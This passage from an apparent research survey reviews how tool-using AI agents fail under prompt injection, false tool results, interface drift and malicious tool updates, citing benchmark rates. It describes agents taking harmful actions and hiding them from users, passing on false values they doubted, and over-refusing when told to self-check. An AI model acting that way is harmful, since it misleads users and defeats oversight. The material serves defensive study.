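The number of steps an agent takes may also help explain why stronger models are not reliably safer. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, which had an attack success rate of 8.4%. Models that took more steps on the unattacked tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50, though longer runs by the same model were no more vulnerable than shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short,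 so this result is weak evidence of resistance.

### What the 2026 tests found

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. There were 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used specialized tools, 15 in which it wrote code and 8 in which it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario was a conversation already under way, with one slot for the attacker's text. Participants could see the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try as often as they liked.

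In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Excluding four scenarios from an opening round, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counts only if it is also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and roughly half of those cases also passed the concealment check. The rates also average over strong and weak attacks. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 counted scenarios, and when the researchers tried 44 of the successful attacks on other models, they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who has one of those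 44 texts therefore has a much better chance of success than 0.5%. But real attackers seldom get to read the conversation beforehand, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

Zhao and colleagues used a more realistic setting, a working virtual machine with live email, chat and web access, plus a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tested 169 attacks meant to steal information, disable the firewall, run unknown code or transfer money. The results varied far more by channel than by model.

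| Where the planted text was (number of attacks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message in a group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
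| All attacks (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The bottom row depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the benchmark includes. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. Without that channel, the model's rate would be about 2%, and with more group-chat cases it would be far higher. The four repository attacks are too few for a reliable rate, and Zhao and colleagues did not repeat runs to measure chance variation.

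An attack's success also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent, the simple command-line agent used in their main tests, and replayed them in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model the same. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Part of that drop may be due to chance, since the replay included only attacks that had already worked once, and Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks sometimes failed on a second try against the same model. Even so, a published success rate for a model in one agent may not carry over to another.

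### Rates in developers' system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in outside content. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-5.6 gave way less often to direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, than to attacks arriving through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

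OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and uses the same approach in this test, so results from an outside tester are a useful check. Gray Swan, which hosted the public competition, tried 1,810 attacks collected from its competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large on both tests, but 8.5% is much less reassuring than 0.21%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers the next versions.

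Cheaper models in the same series are less resistant. In October, OpenAI put the resistance of GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% and that of GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, at 95.80%, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Luna's failure rate is 20 times Astra's.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on an Anthropic card from February 2026, attacks without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios are easy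 to break while others resist nearly every attempt, a difference that a single average hides.

Google's models have improved as well. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall attack success rate in the OpenClaw tests, which used different attacks and a different agent.

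### Fixed rules and what they leave untested

All of these benchmarks change what the agent reads but not how its tools work. In the competition's tool-use scenarios, the tool results were either prepared in advance or written by a language model simulating the tool, so they did not need a database behind them. Nguyen and colleagues start every run of a task in a fresh copy of the same container. Zhao and colleagues used live services, but their test did not rename a tool or have a coworker edit a file.

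This is the right way to measure injection, because a second disturbance would make it hard to tell which one caused a failure. But the transition function T stays the same throughout, so an agent could resist every attack and still fail when a parameter is renamed.

An agent that ignores every instruction in a tool result is safe from injection and could score well on these tests, but it will also ignore a genuine notice that the old form of a call no longer works. Extra suspicion can lower task completion even when the tools stay the same. On a set of especially effective attacks, Nguyen and colleagues cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding explicit warnings about injection to the agent's instructions. The warnings raised task completion for some models but lowered it by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B.

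### Why the final state does not reveal the cause

A successful injection often ends with the agent changing the environment through an ordinary tool call. If the airline agent obeys a planted note and cancels the customer's return flight, the reservation looks the same as if her husband had cancelled it on the website or the agent had misunderstood her. A tester who compares the final database with the expected one learns only that something went wrong. With a log of who made each change, the tester could rule out the husband but still couldn't tell whether the agent obeyed the note or misunderstood the customer, because the agent makes the same call in both cases.

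Zhao and colleagues therefore require evidence both that the attacker's goal came about and that the planted text affected the run. They can check the first in outgoing mail, transaction records and security settings. To check the second, they need the record of what the agent read and did, which they had a language model judge.

Such judgments are far from certain. Nguyen and colleagues scored each run twice, once with fixed checks for traces such as stolen files or altered credentials, and once with a language-model judge that read the whole run. For GPT-4o-mini, the fixed checks gave an attack success rate of 27.1% and the judge gave 33.8%. For GPT-5.4, the fixed checks gave the higher rate, 19.6% compared with the judge's 12.6%. The judge agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks.

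A simpler solution is to give the attacker a goal that leaves an unmistakable trace. In Rashidi's scenarios, the trace was a specific email address, web address or file path. It never appeared in the agent's actions in 20 runs without planted text, so when it appeared in a run with planted text, that text was almost certainly the reason.

That doesn't work for the more plausible actions in the competition, since an assistant might mark an email as read even without an injection. For those actions, the tester needs paired runs with and without the planted text, and several of each, because an agent doesn't always act the same way twice. Nguyen and colleagues made 720 runs without an attack, one for each combination of 40 tasks and 18 models. That is enough to compare averages, but one such run isn't enough to tell whether an agent would have made a particular mistake without the attack.

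## False but well-formed tool results

A tool can also mislead an agent without any planted instruction. In a silent failure, the tool returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error message, such as a reservation lookup that returns 18 May when the stored date is 20 May. In an explicit failure, the agent receives an error, such as a timeout message or a "tool not found" reply.

### How a wrong value travels

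Suppose the customer asks the airline agent to find her a hotel for the night before her return flight.

1. The lookup returns 18 May in the date field, next to the correct name and flight number.
2. The agent accepts the date, because nothing in the reply looks odd.
3. The agent copies the date into its next call, a hotel search for 17 May. The hotel tool works perfectly and returns real rooms for the wrong night.
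4. The agent tells the customer that she flies on 18 May and that it has found her a room.

After step 3, the agent has a second result, which is accurate and fits the false date, so the mistake is harder to see. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) identifies step 2 as the decisive moment. Between 6% and 26% of its faulty runs ended in a confident fabrication, and these began when the agent accepted the bad data the first time it saw it, before any retry.

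*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measures how often one early error reaches the final answer. After the model wrote its first tool call, the test code replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, so an agent asked about London's weather might receive Manchester's. Over 1,085 paired runs, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Many of the agents made malformed calls or none, so the swap often had nothing to act on. In pairs where every call in the altered run executed without error, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents rarely recovered by noticing the odd reply and repeating the call correctly.

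### Bugs, stale caches and malicious servers

Most false results need no attacker. A cache may serve yesterday's record, or a bug may drop part of a request. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 of them answered at least one with a success code and a wrong result. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, ignored a misnamed filter and reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. When the researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 57.8% of runs, and seven open-weight models did so in 89.8%. (Had the provider renamed the filter the week before, the same reply would have come from a change in the tool.)

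Results can also mislead by omission. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) counts incomplete or ambiguous results as silent failures if nobody tells the agent about the limitation. Six of the 14 services that Dip and colleagues could test for this returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

Unlike a bug, the operator of a malicious server can choose a false value that the agent will believe. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters by editing the web search results that 14 models received and counting how often the false answer reached the user. For a question about Germany's chancellor, the false answer could be a former chancellor (believable), an invented name (invented or implausible) or the number 11 (unrelated). Across all questions, agents passed on believable answers 68.0%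 of the time, invented or implausible ones 36.9%, and unrelated ones 12.6%.

An attacker can also target a particular action and adapt the false result to the agent's behavior. In the threat model of *PIPES* (2026), the attacker controls one field of a tool's response and revises its text after seeing how the agent reacts, in order to make the agent order from the attacker's store. Testing a tool before relying on it offers limited protection. *Trust No Tool* (2026) pairs harmless and malicious tools that have the same outward interface. The risk depends on the combination of situation and action, so a few good replies don't show that a tool is safe.

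### Kraishan's test of what agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated file systems, travel booking, share trading and similar software. A fifth of the trials had no fault. The others each had one: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter (labelled "schema drift") or a silent corruption. The fault fired once, and later calls behaved normally. The silent corruption changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, but did not change the environment's state. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never fired.

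A language model then read the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, and labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether there had been a fault. Its labels matched a human coder's in 86% of the cases they both judged.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
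| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Together, the explicit failures come to 91.3%. The presence of an error message affected whether the agent noticed a failure, but what it had to do next hardly mattered. Timeouts and silent corruptions typically occurred at the same step, so timing doesn't explain the gap.

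Agents complained in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the tool call had succeeded (first row), so some of the complaints behind the 58.8% figure would have occurred anyway. If false alarms are equally common with and without a fault, agents noticed the corruption in (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 44% of the trials in which they would otherwise have said nothing. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit failures.

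Three of the six models were reasoning variants, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Kraishan compared each with its non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning variants noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups reached the expected final state about equally often. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because most of the difference in noticing came from one family, Qwen, and an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it. Yang and colleagues looked at the final answer instead and found the opposite for two sizes of Qwen. Reasoning reduced the share of believable false search answers that reached the user from 76% to 58% for one size and from 82% to 63% for the other.

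Kraishan also added a line to the prompt for one pair of models, telling them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues had found in *Tools Fail* (2024) that a short warning helped, but their models judged a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's had to spot the problem during a longer task.

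### Why the final state hides a misread value

Agents missed silent corruption far more often than timeouts, yet the corruption barely changed the environment's final state. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if every field of the environment matched the same model's run without a fault. This score doesn't capture the effect of a false value that the agent only reads, which changes what the agent tells the user but not the database.

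If the customer only asks when she flies home, the agent tells her 18 May, but the run passes because the reservation record still has the correct date, 20 May. If she asks for a flight two days later than her current one, the agent counts from the wrong date and books 20 May instead of 22 May, so the error appears in the record. *τ-bench* would catch both mistakes, provided the date is among the facts it requires the agent to give the customer.

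Kraishan's score is also noisy. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with a confidence interval from 53% to 73%. The missing tool was the only fault that clearly damaged the records, but silent corruption may have done some damage that the test could not detect, since a drop to 60.4% is well within the variation between fault-free runs.

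Scoring the agent's answer solves the problem only if the scorer has the correct answer. Gurram used three language models to judge the paired runs against the benchmark's stored reference texts, which described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but didn't give the correct temperature. The swapped argument raised the error rate by 2.5 points according to the models' majority vote, but by 22.0 points according to Gurram's own checker, which recomputed what the tools should have returned.

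### ToolMaze and its different ranking

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Its tool failures are either explicit or silent, and each kind can be transient or permanent. The last column gives the average for nine models prompted with a warning about faults.

| Label | What the tool returns | How long it lasts | What the agent should do | Recovery rate |
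|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Error message | First call | Retry | 81% |
| P2 | Error message | Every call | Use another route, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| P3 | False result | First call | Retry | 28% |
| P4 | False result | Every call | Use another route, or stop if there is none | 18% |

Silent failures do the most harm in Zhu and colleagues' test and almost none in Kraishan's. Both tests find that agents cope better with a brief explicit error than with the loss of a tool, and that they respond less to faults without an error message. The tests differ in where they place false values and how they judge failure. Zhu and colleagues put each false value in a field that later tools use, and the agent has to retry, find another route or stop. An agent that carries on with the false value fails, whatever the final state. Kraishan altered the reply to an early call, whether or not the rest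 of the task depended on it, and checked only the final state.

ToolMaze's false results are also meant to be obvious. The instructions for generating them require errors that common sense can detect, such as a negative price, Tokyo's weather for a question about Beijing, or a count of 10 beside an empty list. A recovery rate of 28% is therefore poor, but it is weak evidence of how agents would handle a wrong date like 18 May, which contains no clue that it is wrong.

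Unlike Kraishan's extra line, the warning in ToolMaze helped. When the first call returned a false result, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.75% to 27.75%. The ToolMaze prompt was much more specific than Kraishan's line. It listed what to look for in a result, mentioned that other tools might do the same job, and included an instruction to stop and report if no approach worked. Even with the warning, both models completed far fewer tasks than when nothing was wrong, when they completed about 70% or more.

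### Doubting a result and reporting it anyway

An agent can notice a false value and still include it in its answer. Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which the agent questioned a result, and even stated the correct value, before giving the user the false one without a warning.

Trusting a search engine over memory is often sensible because facts change. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. On these questions, believable false search results still replaced correct answers 56.4% of the time, and more than half the time even for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave up correct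 answers 33% to 40% of the time.

Part of the reason seems to be that agents act as if they must produce an answer. Dip and colleagues had seven open-weight models count catalogue records while the catalogue silently miscounted. Even when warned that the count had failed a check, the models gave a wrong number in 70.1% of runs. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", that fell to 18.2%, though the figure for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the surrounding code withheld the suspect number, 1.7% of answers were wrong, but the user got no number in 96% of the faulty runs.

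### Retries, cross-checks and false alarms

Whether checking a tool result again helps depends on what the second check returns. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the source tables intact, so the correct answer was always available. When only one result was false, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 89% of tasks right in one attempt and 100% when it redid the task from scratch. When it was instead given its first answer and asked to verify it, it got only 90% right, perhaps because it anchored on that answer.

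A plain retry does well in this test because the fault is gone by the second attempt. In a controlled follow-up, Tao and Yin chose whether the second attempt would see clean data or the same false data. Given clean data, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews were correct, but none were correct when the false data was repeated. As in the reservation lookup, a second read gives no new information if the fault persists.

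A persistent fault can make a tool worse than useless. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received accurate search results, misleading ones or no evidence, with everything else unchanged. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 52.7 with no evidence and 2.8 with misleading results. When only the early results were misleading, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1, close to its 44.8 with accurate results throughout.

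Some false results give themselves away without a second source. Dip and colleagues use a simple identity for counts, where A and B are conditions on the records:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

If a catalogue of 120 tumour samples ignores the quality filter, it will return a count of 120 both for samples that passed the quality check and for samples that failed it. These counts can't both be true, because they should add up to the total of 120. Comparing the three counts exposes careless errors, but won't expose an adversary who falsifies them all consistently.

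Checking also causes problems when nothing is wrong. Dip and colleagues gave a language-model judge the results of these extra queries, and it flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of fault-free ones. If one run in twenty had a fault, only about 24% of the flagged runs would be faulty. The problems were far worse when the three GPT-5.6 models had to run the check themselves. Their wrong answers under silent faults fell to 4.5%, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

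## Changes to APIs and tools

Interface drift is change over time in a tool's name, parameters, description, defaults or behaviour. It can change what an agent's calls do even when the stored records stay the same. Most drift comes from ordinary maintenance, but some comes from attacks. The agent may get an error message, make a call that succeeds but has a different effect, or never encounter the change.

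### Four kinds of change

Suppose the airline's update tool takes a reservation number and a new return date, plus an optional setting for emailing the customer a confirmation. The programmers could change the tool in four ways.

| What changes | Example | Result of the agent's usual call | What the current description reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | New wording for the date field | Same as before | The new wording |
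| Accepted parameters | "Return date" becomes "inbound date" | Error | The new name |
| Default | Leaving out the email setting now means no email | Success, different effect | The new default, if the programmers documented it |
| Behaviour behind the same description | The update now also drops the customer's seat choice | Success, different effect | Nothing |

Changing a tool's description changes what the agent reads but not the transition function T, so the same call still gives the same result. A false or planted description corrupts the agent's perception. An accurate rewording may lead the agent to act differently without corrupting its perception.

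If the behaviour of an API or tool changes but its description doesn't, T has changed, and the agent can't detect this by rereading the description. Rereading can even make the agent wrongly confident in the old behaviour. If programmers update the description in 80% of the cases where they change the behaviour, finding the old text divides the odds of a change by five, including when the behaviour has changed and nobody documented it.

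The agent can only discover such a change from its effects. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small data store and a replacement with an identical description. The original overwrote old values, but the replacement silently ignored any write to an existing entry. Writing two different values to the same entry and then reading it back exposed the difference. They ran this check on a resettable copy of the store because the check changes the data.

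### Valid calls with a new meaning

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found these problems in released software. GitHub publishes a server with a tool that lets agents create repositories. If an agent calls the tool with only a repository name, version 1.3.0 of the server requests a public repository, while version 1.4.0 requests a private one. Kim and Kang ran both versions against a local recorder, so they created no real repositories.

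They found similar differences in three other servers.

| Server | Older version | Newer version | Description changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Name-only call requests a public repository | Same call requests a private one | Yes |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Call without a network setting turns public access on | Same call turns it off | Yes |
| Reference Git server | Treats an argument as a command option and creates a file | Rejects the call | No |
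| DBHub, a database server | Changes the database even in read-only mode | Rejects the call as a read-only violation | No |

In all four cases the newer version is safer, so an ordinary upgrade does little harm. The danger arises when an agent reads the new description and an old version runs the call:

1. The model reads the description of GitHub's version 1.4.0. It wants a private repository, so it leaves the visibility setting out.
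2. The call waits, perhaps for a person to approve it.
3. In the meantime the operator goes back to version 1.3.0, or the network sends the call to a copy of the server that still runs it.
4. The old version accepts the call and requests a public repository.

The model read an accurate description and wrote a valid call, and the person approved exactly the text that ran. Kim and Kang reproduced the failure with two old and two new copies of the server running side by side. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on an invented tool whose default changed while the model's calls awaited approval. All 12 calls ran under the new default, although the server had sent notice that its tools had changed.

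DBHub and the Git server are harder cases because their descriptions stayed the same. An agent using DBHub in read-only mode has good reason to think that its queries can't alter anything. With version 0.22.2, that belief would have been wrong even before any update. After the fix, a call that used to work returns an error.

Better prompting helped only with the choice of arguments. A model that explicitly asks for a private repository gets one from either version. But in a test of such prompts, nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different version from the one the model had read about. In eight trials of rereading the description, the software never requested a fresh copy from the server.

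Kim and Kang's solution is a program that ties each call to the version the model read about. The program lets another version run a call only after checking that that call would stay within the effects the user allowed. They tested it on six calls written for version 1.4.0 when only version 1.3.0 was available to run them. The program let through the three that explicitly asked for a private repository and blocked the three that relied on the default.

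These cases show that the problem occurs in real releases, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because Kim and Kang selected releases that contained such changes.

### How often tools change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, collected 9,273 published versions of 515 real servers that use the Model Context Protocol. By the servers' latest versions, programmers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and retired another 22.1%.

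Descriptions in a public directory change more slowly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the protocol's official registry for 89 days. Over 30 days, 11.9% of server entries changed in some way, but the description changed in only 3.3%. These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, not the longer text that an agent reads for each tool. Bharti also notes that the data don't cover how the tools behaved.

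Chen and colleagues recorded what the tools returned. They chose 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers, fixed the version of each server, and sent the same requests eleven times over 77 days. They counted a tool as drifted if its answers changed by more than they had varied on the first day. Seven tools drifted, although every recorded version number stayed the same:

- Three were weather tools, whose answers changed with the weather data.
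- One recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its measured distance from the original answers rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55, for reasons the researchers could not identify.
- Three changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation, because the servers' version numbers did not fix the version of a library they used.

None of the seven is a clear change in T. The weather tools correctly reported an environment that had changed by itself, and the reinstalled tools described the same invalid input in new words. Since all 59 tools were read-only, the study couldn't have found an action whose effect had changed. It does show that an agent may see different output from a tool even when the tool's version number is held constant.

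### Tests with invented changes

Real changes are hard to use in a benchmark because old servers often stop working. Most tests therefore use invented ones.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, edited the tool information shown to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and compared its calls with the correct ones. The edits kept each tool's function the same. On 300 tasks, each with one tool to begin with, they had these effects:

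| Change | Correct before | Correct after | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description text, including examples with old field names | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Names and order of parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 |

Baseline scores varied by three tasks from run to run, so losses of two or four tasks could be chance. The extra tool caused most of the losses. Renaming a parameter had little effect because the model could read the new name before writing the call.

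To check whether their changes were realistic, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 entries from the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched closely, three were similar and two were larger redesigns that the test did not cover. Eleven entries show that such changes happen, but are too few to show how often each kind occurs.

Liu and colleagues tested longer tasks that combine several servers. A language model rewrote the servers' code in up to five rounds, following patterns from the real version histories and keeping the original functions working. A second language model scored the agents from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 with the original servers to 6.24 in the fifth round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77.

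Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, and removing one lowered them by 0.13. Rewording a tool's description lowered them by 0.81, far more than Chattopadhyay and colleagues' results would suggest. One of Liu and colleagues' examples may explain why. An agent had to list morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city and found them all. With the new description, which mentioned that another tool could supply station codes, the agent looked up the codes, searched only one pair of stations and missed the other trains. A description can therefore change an agent's plan even if every old call still works. The averages are less certain than they look because the model that rewrote the code also chose which change to make to which tool.

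Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 real historical versions. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones. The researchers take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same problems. However, the agents did worse on the older software, perhaps because the tasks suited the current tools better. The result shows that scores depend on the version, but it does not show that updates make tools harder to use.

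The agents in both studies started each task with the current descriptions and no experience of the old tools. They had no outdated expectations, so the tests mainly measure how well an agent reads a new or more crowded interface. A test of changed dynamics has to change the tool after the agent has learned how it works, either during the task or between tasks that the agent remembers.

### What goes wrong after a change

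Agents often write calls in an old format. They may have learned it in training, copied it from an outdated example or used it successfully minutes earlier. This is the easiest failure to catch, because a program can compare the call with the current list of parameters before sending it. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' main runs, the changes made the model fail 67 tasks it had previously got right, 22 on one benchmark and 45 on another. In 65 of these cases the call was visibly invalid or incomplete. Telling the model exactly what was wrong fixed 52 of them.

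Asking the model again without any new information barely helped. Accuracy on the two benchmarks went from 71.3% to 72.7% and from 59.0% to 61.0%. Retrying is a sensible response to a temporary fault, but a call with a renamed parameter will fail every time. If the error message doesn't identify the problem, repeated failure is itself evidence of a permanent change. Suppose one error in ten is permanent, and a temporary fault has an even chance of clearing before each retry. After n failed retries, the odds that the error is permanent are

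(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 2ⁿ

After four failed retries the probability is 64%, and after seven it is 93%. An agent still sending the same call by then should reread the tool's description or look for another tool. Liu and colleagues found that changed servers led agents to do more of this trial and error but did not significantly increase invalid calls.

A successful call with a new and unwanted effect is harder to detect. The name-only GitHub call would pass any check of its format, and no error message would prompt the agent to look again. Some benchmarks would also fail to detect certain effects. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents on successive versions of a set of tools. It counts a task as successful if the agent's changes to the database include all the required ones, so an extra change would not lower the score.

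### Stored procedures that outlive the tool

Many agents save instructions or code that worked and reuse them. Du (2026) calls this procedural memory in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* and warns that outdated memories can be worse than none. A saved procedure still relies on an old expectation of T long after the current description has corrected it.

In *Δτ-Bench*, methods for updating saved skills helped at first but did not keep up as the tools kept changing. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) changes tools and databases together from one version to the next. In its tests, memory methods designed for unchanging tools often reduced tool calls but also lowered task completion. *EvoArena* (2026) applies the same idea to command-line work by moving files, changing commands and making the checks on the result stricter.

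One remedy is to check a procedure before using it. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, do this with a program called SkillGuard:

1. It finds every web address, version number, setting and similar detail in the saved procedure.
2. A language model decides which details the procedure depends on. A version number in an installation command matters, but the same number in a comment does not.
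3. The program compares the important details, which Fan and colleagues call contracts, with known changes or with public sources such as software registries.
4. If a contract no longer holds, a language model gets that detail to repair.

The benchmark has 174 changes proposed by a language model, 107 real ones from software registries and changelogs, and 599 controls with no change that matters. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls, while a simpler checker without step 2 had a false alarm rate of 40%. With the best language model, SkillGuard found 76% of the changes when it had a list of changes to compare against. In a separate check of 49 real procedures against live sources, at least 86% of SkillGuard's warnings were correct.

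Language models repaired 78% of the outdated procedures in one round when told which contract had failed, but only 10% when told just that something was out of date. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one was gone, so the 78% doesn't show that the repaired procedures worked. These contracts can't detect a change like DBHub's if the procedure doesn't mention the behaviour and no public record describes it.

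A repaired procedure may run without errors and still be wrong. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. One change, for example, makes a priority level print as "3" instead of its name. Another makes a sum slightly more accurate, so it no longer matches totals stored in a ledger.

In the main part of the study, each repair was a combination of prepared code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and test it on hidden inputs. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, written with the release note in mind, cut this to 6.5%. Typical inputs often give the same result before and after the change, whereas the release note shows where the results should differ.

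The extra input helped less when the wrong repairs were harder to spot. The check still accepted 16.8% of deliberately deceptive repairs. When models wrote whole programs, it lowered the pass rate of wrong but cleanly running programs from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote few wrong programs. The method also needs a release note, which is missing when a tool changes without notice.

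### Tools altered after approval

A tool's owner, or someone who has taken over the tool, can wait until people trust it and then alter it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, includes both swapped descriptions and harmful code added behind an unchanged interface. According to the catalogue, current client programs do not warn users when a tool's definition changes.

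The email company Postmark reported a real case in which an impostor published an email tool called postmark-mcp under Postmark's name, built trust over 15 versions, and then added code that secretly copied every email to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public database entry about the tool, dates the malicious code to version 1.0.16. The security company Koi pointed out that an agent using the tool would see only that each email had been sent successfully.

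This attack disturbs both the dynamics and the agent's perception. The same call to send an email now has an extra effect, so T has changed. The success message is accurate but omits that effect, as does the tool's description. The attacker could do both because the same code sends the email and writes the success message. A maintainer who made an honest change would have good reason to document it, while an attacker needs to hide what the call did.

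The usual response to either disturbance alone would fail here. An agent that suspects a false report might check that the email arrived, which it did, and miss the extra copies. If it suspects a changed tool, it might reread the description, but the attacker controls that too. The extra copies would show up only in an independent source, such as the mail provider's record of recipients.

A malicious change can also affect only what a tool reports. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) tested servers that behave correctly for a set number of calls and then turn malicious. In one attack, the server returns information about a different item from the one the agent requested, either by changing the request before running it or by rewriting the answer afterwards. For a lookup, both methods mislead the agent in the same way. If the airline's update tool were attacked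 like this, changing the request would alter a stranger's reservation, while rewriting the answer would only misreport a correct update.

Nine kinds of attack succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A program that compared new replies with the server's earlier honest ones reduced this to 42.7%. The average combines attacks on reports with attempts to steal information, so it doesn't show how well agents notice a changed effect.

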